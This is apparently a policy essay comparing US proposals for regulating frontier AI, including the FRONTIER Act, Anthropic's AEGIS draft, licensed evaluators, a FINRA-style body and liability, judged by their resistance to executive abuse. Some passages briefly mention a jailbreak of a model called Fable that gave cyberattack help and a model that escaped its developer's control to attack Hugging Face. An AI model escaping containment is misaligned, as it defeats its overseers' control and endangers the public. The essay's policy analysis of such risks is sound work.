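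The FRONTIER Act also contains a version of the exclusive procedure discussed earlier. No official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once. This protection is valuable, but it applies only if the official acts "on the ground" of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who instead cites foreign spies, sabotage of military systems or consumer deception can argue that the clause does not apply.

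### Who would control the FRONTIER Act's judgements

The secretary would consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system day to day, but would not need that official's agreement. Presidents usually nominate under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, but the commerce secretary would appoint this one alone, and the bill does not limit the secretary's power to dismiss the appointee. The Under Secretary would therefore depend entirely on the secretary, the official the White House is most likely to pressure. The sponsors could at least have tried to give the Under Secretary a fixed term, because *Trump v. Slaughter* did not explicitly settle whether Congress may protect lower officials whom agency heads appoint.

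#### Benefits against catastrophes

The Under Secretary would license private independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the largest developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. At least every six months, an IVO would judge whether each developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

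Suppose Larch's model would produce $3 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe the IVO fears would kill 100,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $13 million, the catastrophe would cost $1.3 trillion.

| Estimated chance of the catastrophe | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $130 million | Passes easily |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.3 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 100 | $13 billion | Fails |

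Careful experts could disagree by a factor of ten about something that has never happened, so an assessor under pressure could choose the answer without saying anything plainly false. The bill doesn't define benefits either, so an official could count a military lead over China to help a friendly developer, or leave it out if he disliked Larch. The test also sets no maximum level of danger. If Larch's model were worth $20 billion, it would pass even with a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people.

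The test is right to count benefits, because a regulator that looks only at risks will block useful models. But it mixes the scientific question of how dangerous a model is with the policy question of how much danger is worth accepting. Whelan thinks an administration may openly answer the policy question but should leave the scientific one to scientists. It would be better if the IVO published its risk estimate separately and somebody accountable to voters made the trade-off.

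The government can also influence the IVOs. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail the test, unless the IVO had already found the problem and recommended an adequate repair. An IVO that approves Larch's model could therefore lose its business if the Under Secretary reaches a different result on the test. The secretary does not have to weigh benefits at all before issuing an emergency order.

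#### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but can't lower them, so a hostile official can't use them to extend the law to a small developer whose founder has displeased the president. Ball's main example of creeping jurisdiction is an agency that changes a computing threshold at will. Under this bill, the agency could change it only to reduce regulation.

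The opposite danger remains, because an administration that wanted to stop enforcing the law could raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 operations and exempt most or all developers. The Under Secretary would first have to propose the change publicly, take comments, and explain why the new threshold still covered the dangerous models. The change could take effect only 180 days after publication. A court could review the explanation, but only if someone with standing sued.

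Raising the computing threshold would also mean that developers who fall below it could no longer insist that officials use the exclusive procedure, which applies only to frontier models. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less computing, and only Congress could extend the law to them. The European Union handles this problem better by letting the Commission move its threshold in either direction, subject to a veto by legislators.

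### What Anthropic's draft would change

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, written in September. In November *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described it as an early, private draft. Anthropic has a clear interest in the bill, because it would be one of the few companies the law regulates and the June export order had already taken its best products offline. A high bar for halting a model would protect it from both vindictive and justified orders.

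Anthropic's draft bill sets the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act and requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that Commerce officials could not shut a model down themselves and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

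| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a listed cause | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale, from a shorter list of causes |
| Who makes the finding? | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary, and then a judge |
| Remedy | The secretary suspends or restricts development, release or internal use | The judge does |
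| When does a court rule? | After a final order, which may come 45 days into the suspension | Before the model goes offline |
| Who has the burden of proof? | The secretary at the department's own hearing, the developer in court | The Commerce Department |
| Who can change the thresholds? | The Under Secretary can raise those for computing and company size; Congress sets the level of harm | In practice Congress, since officials could write very few rules |
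| What may other officials do? | Nothing on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | They may not suspend a model, but export controls and other national security powers remain |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government halt a model likely to kill only a few people. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since the government should rarely shut down a product used by millions, and liability and criminal law still apply below the threshold. This case is weaker for incident reports, which take a developer little effort. Anthropic seems to have accepted this in part, because its draft would require a report when a model breaks out of containment and reaches outside systems, even if nobody dies.

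### The safeguards Anthropic proposed in June

The draft grew out of Anthropic's policy paper *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which listed ways to stop an agency from abusing a power to block models. The paper presented them as options that legislators could combine.

Court enforcement would require an agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. In an emergency, the agency could act provisionally, but its action would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. The AEGIS draft takes the stricter approach and requires a court ruling before a remedy can take effect. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act provisionally but does not require a court to confirm their actions.

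Under what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an independent evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of risk. A hostile secretary could then do nothing to Larch without citing a violation. But evaluators miss things. Amazon's researchers, not an official evaluator, found the Fable jailbreak, and an agency under this limit might have had to wait for an evaluator to repeat their work.

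The framework also proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard, and not favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to its models. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for emergency orders. Adding one would reduce safety very little, and Larch could use it in court by showing that the secretary ignored the same flaw in a rival's model. Courts already treat unexplained differences in treatment as evidence that a decision was arbitrary, but an express rule would make the claim simpler and entitle Larch to ask for the test results.

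In November, Amodei went beyond the framework in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would apply to every developer, and officials would have little to decide beyond what counts as "much stronger". They would have far more discretion over blocking training, because they would be predicting the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, and judges often defer to such predictions. Court approval and equal treatment would therefore matter more for the power to block training than for any power in the September draft.

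### The case against the draft

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes criticisms from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that advocates for AI safeguards. Calvin thinks the AEGIS draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He points out that, even if a catastrophe were imminent, Commerce would have to show in detail, without deference from the court, that no alternative to halting the model would prevent it. The judge would have to consider how a halt would hurt the developer and others, but the draft lists no considerations in favor of one.

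His point that courts defer to officials on national security and scientific predictions can also be used against his argument. A dishonest secretary would rely on that deference, as the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon suggests, so requiring Commerce to prove its case is probably the draft's best protection against a pretext. The other two requirements are harder to defend. A judge can nearly always imagine an alternative that might work, and the cost to the developer should count for very little if the danger is real.

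Calvin also objects that the draft appears to stop states from suspending a model to protect their residents, even through a court. Eight states have already asked a court to bar OpenAI from testing more advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Congress took that power away from the states and made the federal power very hard to use, a dangerous model could stay available because nobody could act in time.

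Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, is milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He says even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken those two powers if they did not trust the executive, because they are the ones a president could most easily abuse against a disliked developer. He is more critical of the rules for evaluators, who would register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and whom developers would choose and pay. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome review at the lowest price.

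He and the Cato Institute have opposite complaints about private evaluators. Before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and the Cato Institute called the draft's system of licensed evaluators a "pseudo-independent testing regime". The criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, in which the Under Secretary issues the licences instead of CAISI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer. In November Trahan described a version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

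Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wants a court to be able to act quickly, as it can when a workplace is dangerous. "But the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", he wrote, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Requiring court approval first doesn't have to make the process slow. Under the workplace safety law he seems to have in mind, the labor secretary asks a district judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Cimino also said Anthropic would revise the parts of its draft bill on state law.

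Mowshowitz is not persuaded, because he thinks a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent, unlike most mistakes in a factory, so the government has to take the model down first and argue later. He takes the potential for abuse seriously, but notes that officials already act this way without a statute, as they did with Fable. He would prefer a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act would create a formal power but does not give developers a quick way to challenge its use.

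### The June jailbreak under each text

The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 shows how the two texts would work. Suppose Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had responded to Amazon's warning with an order under the FRONTIER Act instead of export controls.

Lutnick would have needed a preliminary determination that Fable could give people help that was "not publicly available" with a cyber weapon, on a scale that threatened over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. That would be a strong defence if help from a rival's chatbot counts as publicly available. But the bill separately excludes only information available from a source "other than a foundation model", so Lutnick could argue that Congress did not want developers to excuse one dangerous model by citing another. Anthropic would do better to rely on its claim that the flaws were already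 known, since a published list of flaws would be a source other than a foundation model.

Lutnick would not need to prove his case at this stage, because the bill requires only a preliminary determination. It also sets no minimum notice period, so he might have defended the 90 minutes' notice that Anthropic says it got.

| | Latest date for an order served on 12 June |
|---|---|
| Congressional committees receive a copy | 15 June |
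| Anthropic requests a hearing | 22 June |
| The secretary decides a request made that day | 22 July |
| The provisional order lapses | 27 July |

Anthropic would have been better off in some ways. The order would have had to identify the jailbreak and the repair that would end the restriction, so Anthropic would not have had to guess. Lutnick could also have exempted vetted organisations from the start. But Anthropic would have gained almost nothing on judicial review, the most important safeguard against abuse, because ordinary review would not have been available by the time Lutnick lifted the real order, after 18 days.

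Under the AEGIS draft, Fable would have stayed online until a judge ruled. The Commerce Department would have had to explain why no milder measure would work, and Anthropic could have offered a new classifier or temporary limits on coding requests. The department would probably have lost on the public evidence or obtained a much narrower order. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have used it before the judge ruled. A duty judge who could rule within hours would reduce that risk.

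The two texts might not have prevented the order Lutnick issued. He said the models might reach foreign military intelligence users, which is a different ground from an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could argue that the jailbreak was the real reason and that the FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure therefore applied, but it would have to prove this. Anthropic's position is clearer and worse under the AEGIS draft, because the bar on halting models is aimed at officials outside Commerce and the export order came from Commerce. Cimino also says the draft leaves export controls in place. A secretary who expected to lose before the judge could therefore send an export-control letter instead.

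### A purely political pretext

Now suppose that Larch's model is no more dangerous than rival models, and the president wants to punish Larch's founder for criticising him. The commerce secretary announces that the model may soon escape human control.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could serve a provisional order without a technical assessment by saying there was no time for notice. Larch would ask for a hearing, and the secretary would pick the hearing officer. The order would lapse on day 45 without the secretary ever issuing a final order, so no court would examine the evidence unless Larch persuaded one to hear a constitutional claim. Congress would have a copy of the order, but when congressional committees received notice of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic without an explanation, they did not ask for one.

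The secretary would find it harder to sustain the lie beyond 45 days, because a final order needs written findings and a court could reject a contrived reason, as the Supreme Court did in the census case. The secretary must also apply any test methods the department has published, but this gives an unscrupulous secretary a reason not to publish any.

Under the AEGIS draft, the secretary would have to bring this story to a judge before acting against Larch. Most baseless requests would probably fail, but some might succeed, especially if the judge heard only the government's side at first. The phone records programme showed that a judge's approval is not always a serious check.

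The difference also affects threats that nobody carries out. Under the earlier rule, Larch gives in to a private request when doing so costs less than the expected sanction for refusing (D < qS). Suppose Larch earns $20 million a day from its model, and the chance of a sanction, q, is 5 percent. The table compares the two texts with the provisional version of court enforcement in Anthropic's framework, assuming a court must rule within a week. The figures for the AEGIS draft are based on the assumption that one baseless request in ten succeeds and keeps the model offline for 14 days.

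| Design | Expected cost of a baseless attempt (S) | Larch gives in to any request that costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: 45 days without a court | $900 million | $45 million |
| Act first, court rules within 7 days | $140 million | $7 million |
| AEGIS draft: court rules first | $28 million | $1.4 million |

The figures are invented, but the gaps between them are large enough to remain even if the figures are substantially wrong. The middle design looks like the best compromise. It lets the government stop a dangerous model the same day, as Mowshowitz wants, and removes about 84 percent of the leverage that the FRONTIER Act would give a dishonest official. The Act's sponsors could adopt this design by changing a few lines so that a provisional order lapses after a week unless a judge extends it.

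None of these designs would help Larch if the president used a different power against it. The Pentagon could call Larch a supply chain risk, because refusing to buy a product does not suspend it, and neither text limits procurement. The FTC could accuse Larch of deceiving consumers about political bias.

A president could also protect a political ally. Suppose Larch's rival has donated to the president's campaign, and an evaluator reports that its model poses an imminent danger. Both texts require that report to reach Commerce within 72 hours, but both would let the secretary ignore it. The FRONTIER Act would still let a state seek an injunction under its general laws, since it mainly overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. If Calvin reads the AEGIS draft correctly, it would block the state from seeking one, and the model would keep running as long as the secretary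 did nothing.

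## Proposals to move safety judgements outside the executive

Both bills depend on a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. Other proposals would let private evaluators, an industry body, a separate agency or the courts make some of the secretary's judgements. None of them removes the president's influence completely.

### Licensed private evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would license private evaluators. This is a version of "regulatory markets", an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have promoted since 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that legislatures can't turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough, and that leaving the job to industry takes decisions about values away from officials who answer to voters.

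In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants. It might require that a model not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed evaluators each devise their own tests for that result, and every developer has to hire one. The evaluators compete for customers, but *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) relies on the government to suspend or revoke the licence of any evaluator whose methods fall short.

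A year before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer could ask a private body to certify its safety practices and audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries and damage, over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. A reckless or deceitful developer would lose this protection. The protection also wouldn't cover a model that escaped from its developer's own systems, so OpenAI could still have faced a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face.

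| | Hadfield's regulatory markets | Ball's private governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The government sets the result, and evaluators choose the tests | Each private body writes its own |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| What does a developer without approval lose? | Its good standing with the government, and it faces penalties | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
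| Who licenses the evaluators? | The government | A government commission |

In both designs, whoever grants the licences can put pressure on the evaluators who judge the models. Hadfield accepts that her design "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the evaluators well. She considers the risk that officials will be overworked, ill-informed or corrupt, but not the risk that a president will act out of personal hostility.

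Suppose a White House aide tells the head of the firm that evaluates Larch, the invented developer from earlier, that renewing the firm's licence will be difficult while Larch remains a client. The firm drops Larch, and other evaluators infer that they should refuse Larch too. Under a regulatory market, Larch now faces penalties even though no official has made any finding about its model. The threat would probably be illegal under *Vullo*, which concerned similar pressure on insurers, but Larch could challenge it only if it learned about the conversation.

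Ball's version gives a president less to threaten with, because Larch could release its model without a certificate. Revoking an evaluator's licence would also be a clumsy way to punish one company, because all of the evaluator's clients would lose their protection from lawsuits, including any that the president liked. Ball intended this shared loss of protection to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient evaluator.

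The president could control Dean Ball's proposed licensing commission more easily than it appears. Its members would include officials whom the president can dismiss, such as the director of the White House science office, and others appointed by Congress and the president. Congress probably couldn't make its own appointments, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that it cannot appoint people who exercise executive power. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports the plan but thinks it suits AI that companies develop in an open market, not in secret. That condition seems less likely to hold now that the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for federal review.

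California has shown how quickly an executive can ask more of such a system. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which created a voluntary state credential for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which will make AI auditors register with a state agency. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of stationing verifiers inside frontier companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This was not capture, because he acted openly and asked experts for advice, but a less scrupulous governor could use the same position to make other demands.

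#### Who hires the evaluator

The more familiar danger is that evaluators will favour the companies that pay them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that most of these proposals would let developers choose and pay their evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

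An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

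Random assignment would suit AI well because neither the developer nor an official would choose the evaluator. But it needs a reasonable number of evaluators, and there may not be enough work to support them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Although government assessors would be more independent of the developers, they would not be more independent of the president.

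### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A firm it expels can hardly stay in the brokerage business. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite or delete them, and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties before they reach a federal court.

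Google proposed a similar body for frontier AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Fortune (2026) reports that developers would pay for the body and submit their models voluntarily at first, but the government could later make the system compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, by Eastland and Cook, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan. It adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design a regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. By late September, however, President Trump and the leading companies were endorsing a looser kind of self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

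In August, David Sacks said that the "self" in "self-regulatory" was "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release (quoted in Freedom Bunker). He also called the idea a "Trojan horse" that would begin with voluntary standards and end with compulsory ones, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

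Sacks is right about the likely direction, since Hassabis's plan openly allows for compulsory testing. The history of FINRA also supports him. The Cato Institute recounts that when Congress let stock exchanges govern themselves in 1934, the SEC was meant to have only a residual role. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door". After failures by the exchanges, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency came to control much of what the private bodies did.

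The Constitution also bars Congress from giving a private body the power to coerce companies unless a government agency supervises it. In a case brought by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerage firms, probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI regulator modelled on FINRA would probably face the same obstacle if it wanted to bar a developer from the market. Government review would slow it down in an emergency and give the executive the last word on the decisions that a president might most want to influence.

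#### What the president could and couldn't reach

Sacks's charge is less convincing when applied to the board. Thomas points out that no supervising agency can be truly independent after the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of agencies like the FTC, but a private board might be. In his design, most members would come from outside the industry and serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could dismiss them. A new member would need majorities among both the industry members and the independent ones. The supervisor could veto a candidate but not install one. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the board, within limits set in the statute, so neither Congress nor any single developer could easily cut its funding.

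The details of these proposals matter because the leadership of a similar body has repeatedly changed after a new president took office. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 as a nonprofit corporation that inspects auditors, and let the SEC appoint its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that had protected those members from dismissal without cause. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, a few months after President Biden took office. In 2025, under President Trump, the next chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

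Even with a protected board, Thomas's supervisor would keep several ways to hurt Larch. It would approve the body's budget and could enforce the rules against developers directly. It would also decide which developers the rules covered, and could rule case by case on companies that seemed designed to evade them. Thomas gives it this last power because established companies would otherwise draw the boundary to suit themselves, but the power also creates an opening for capture by the executive.

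The design does better against a president who wants no enforcement. Existing rules would stay in force until the supervisor changed them, and the supervisor would have to give reasons that a court could review. A commerce secretary redirected the AI Safety Institute with a press release, but dismantling the supervisor would take much longer.

That independence would weaken democratic accountability, because voters could not remove a board that was too strict or too lax. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea for AI but notes that the same publication had recently attacked such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. The industry could also capture the board, because the companies praising the plan would elect some of its members and their staff would help to write the rules. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*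 (2026) reports that Amodei answered Sacks's wider charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. A board on which the largest developers vote would make that harder to guarantee.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The Cato Institute instead proposes several small private bodies, each specialising in one danger under the agency that already handles it, such as the Homeland Security Department's cyber agency for hacking. These bodies would develop tests and audit developers, while the government would keep the power to block a model or impose penalties, subject to fixed deadlines and court review. Having several bodies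 would prevent any one of them from becoming too powerful, but the president can dismiss the head of every agency involved.

### A separate AI agency

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026, wants a "Cabinet-Level, Independent AI Safety Agency". His campaign plan, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, would give it the power to "inspect labs, block releases, and order a pause or command a shutdown". An earlier version of the plan, published in July, compared the agency to the FDA. Common Dreams reports that by October he thought that didn't go far enough and supported a pause in AI development.

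It is hard for a cabinet-level body to be independent, because members of the cabinet advise the president and serve for as long as the president wants them. Congress could instead create a commission with long terms and seats for both parties, but after *Slaughter* the president could almost certainly dismiss its members too if the commission had the power to block a model.

Unlike a private body, El-Sayed's agency could order a shutdown without another agency's approval, so it would be the fastest of these designs in an emergency. Voters would also know whom to blame for its decisions. For the same reasons, it would be the most valuable to capture. A president who wanted to stop Larch would need to persuade or replace only one person.

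Ball had earlier warned about lobbying, and in his 2025 paper he also asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept one in regulation. Part of the answer is that someone has to make a single binding decision about whether a dangerous model stays online, although competing evaluators can speed up the search for good tests.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. A president could abuse this law without making any decision, by leaving the agency without a leader or delaying its rules to prolong the pause. A president who wanted the pause to end could rush out weak rules. A deadline that a court could enforce would reduce the risk of delay but not the risk of weak rules.

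### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts can judge a developer's safety practices after an accident without the executive's permission. Injured people sue, a judge or jury decides whether the developer took enough care, and the developer pays damages if it did not. The president can't dismiss the judge or order private plaintiffs to drop the case, so liability is one of the few safeguards that would still work if he told every agency to leave a favoured company alone.

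Ball argues against relying on tort liability because most cases settle or fail before trial, so they produce few clear rules, and because juries award very different sums for similar injuries. By his account, only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with around 85 percent under the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. He also thinks a company selling general intelligence can't reasonably be held responsible for everything its customers do with it, any more than a telephone company can be for fraud committed by phone.

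But his solution gives up some of the independence that makes liability useful. Certification would protect a developer from many lawsuits, and a government commission would license the bodies that grant it. A president with a friendly commission could help a careless ally get that protection. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes keeping liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, so that developers have a reason to take their other duties seriously. Connecticut has chosen a compromise for its trial of private verifiers, in which certification will help a company in court but not fully protect it.

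The Institute for Law & AI suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a stronger reason than a hired evaluator to inspect the developer properly. The government would still have to decide how much insurance was enough and which insurers qualified. This approach has had limits in nuclear power, where American reactor operators have to carry insurance but Congress has capped their liability since 1957, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

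### Expiry dates, public reasons and the consent of Congress

An expiry date makes Congress decide again whether officials should have a power. The section of the Patriot Act that the government used to justify its phone records programme had an expiry date, and Congress extended it several times. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and when the section expired in 2015, Congress restored it only with a ban on bulk collection. The expiry date gave opponents a chance to restrict the power, but they could use it only because of Snowden's leak.

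Expiry works best when a power ends unless Congress votes to keep it. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, a president can generally keep renewing an emergency unless Congress stops him. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because it lets the commerce secretary renew a safety order alone.

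An expiry date may end a useful power by accident. The federal programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 when the Senate failed to renew it. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting the date well after an election and applying it only to the power to halt models, so that inspections and reporting continue.

Requiring officials to publish their reasons and report to Congress is less burdensome, but it depends on somebody reading what they send, and no committee pressed Hegseth when his letters about Anthropic left out the required explanation. A stronger rule would make an order lapse if the official who issued it had not sent a full explanation by a fixed date, and would let the developer ask a judge to enforce the lapse. A classified annex could hold any details that would help attackers.

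The Institute for Law & AI has also proposed requiring legislative consent before the government uses AI in certain major ways. Like the laws Patel wants, such a rule would limit the government's own use of AI rather than what developers may build. The consent would have to be a law, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot veto executive action by itself.

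Requiring congressional consent could delay a use of AI that the armed forces urgently needed. Congress might also consent too broadly. In 2001 it authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and for two decades presidents of both parties used that vote to justify military action in countries that few of its supporters had in mind. An authorisation for AI would need to name the specific use and include an expiry date.

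### Laws that "fail gracefully"

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, from May 2026, argues that legislators should plan for a bad administration, just as engineers design aircraft to land after an engine fails. Most AI policy has assumed that the executive will supply the expertise and enforcement. President Biden's reporting rules therefore disappeared on his successor's first day. The essay treats this as a general problem rather than one peculiar to President Trump, since no party can expect its allies to hold office forever.

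The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an employee who reports a serious danger to the public from AI, even if the developer has broken no law. An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court. A hostile department could still issue a bad decision before the deadline, but it could not block the complaint indefinitely by failing to decide it.

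Asterisk also proposes that Congress have its own technical experts, as it did when it funded the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. A new office could test models and publish the results, and the president could not dismiss its staff. It could not order a developer to withdraw a model, because the Supreme Court does not let officials who answer to Congress carry out the laws. Larch could show a judge the office's findings if a secretary invented a danger to punish it, and state attorneys general could use the findings in their own lawsuits if the secretary ignored a real danger in a rival's model. Congress could still close the office by cutting off its funding, as it did with the last one.

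The essay's plan for the states is weaker. The FTC would run a network of technical experts, legally protected from political interference, to help state attorneys general. *Slaughter*, decided a month after the essay appeared, makes that protection doubtful. A network based at public universities or in an office under Congress would be harder for the president to shut down.

Spreading power in this way also slows an administration that is acting well. Asterisk accepts the delay because it considers erring towards decentralisation safer while AI is still spreading. Delay is easier to accept for whistleblower complaints and technical advice than when a model is already helping someone attack a power grid. Someone must then be able to act within hours, and for now only the executive has the staff and classified information to do so.
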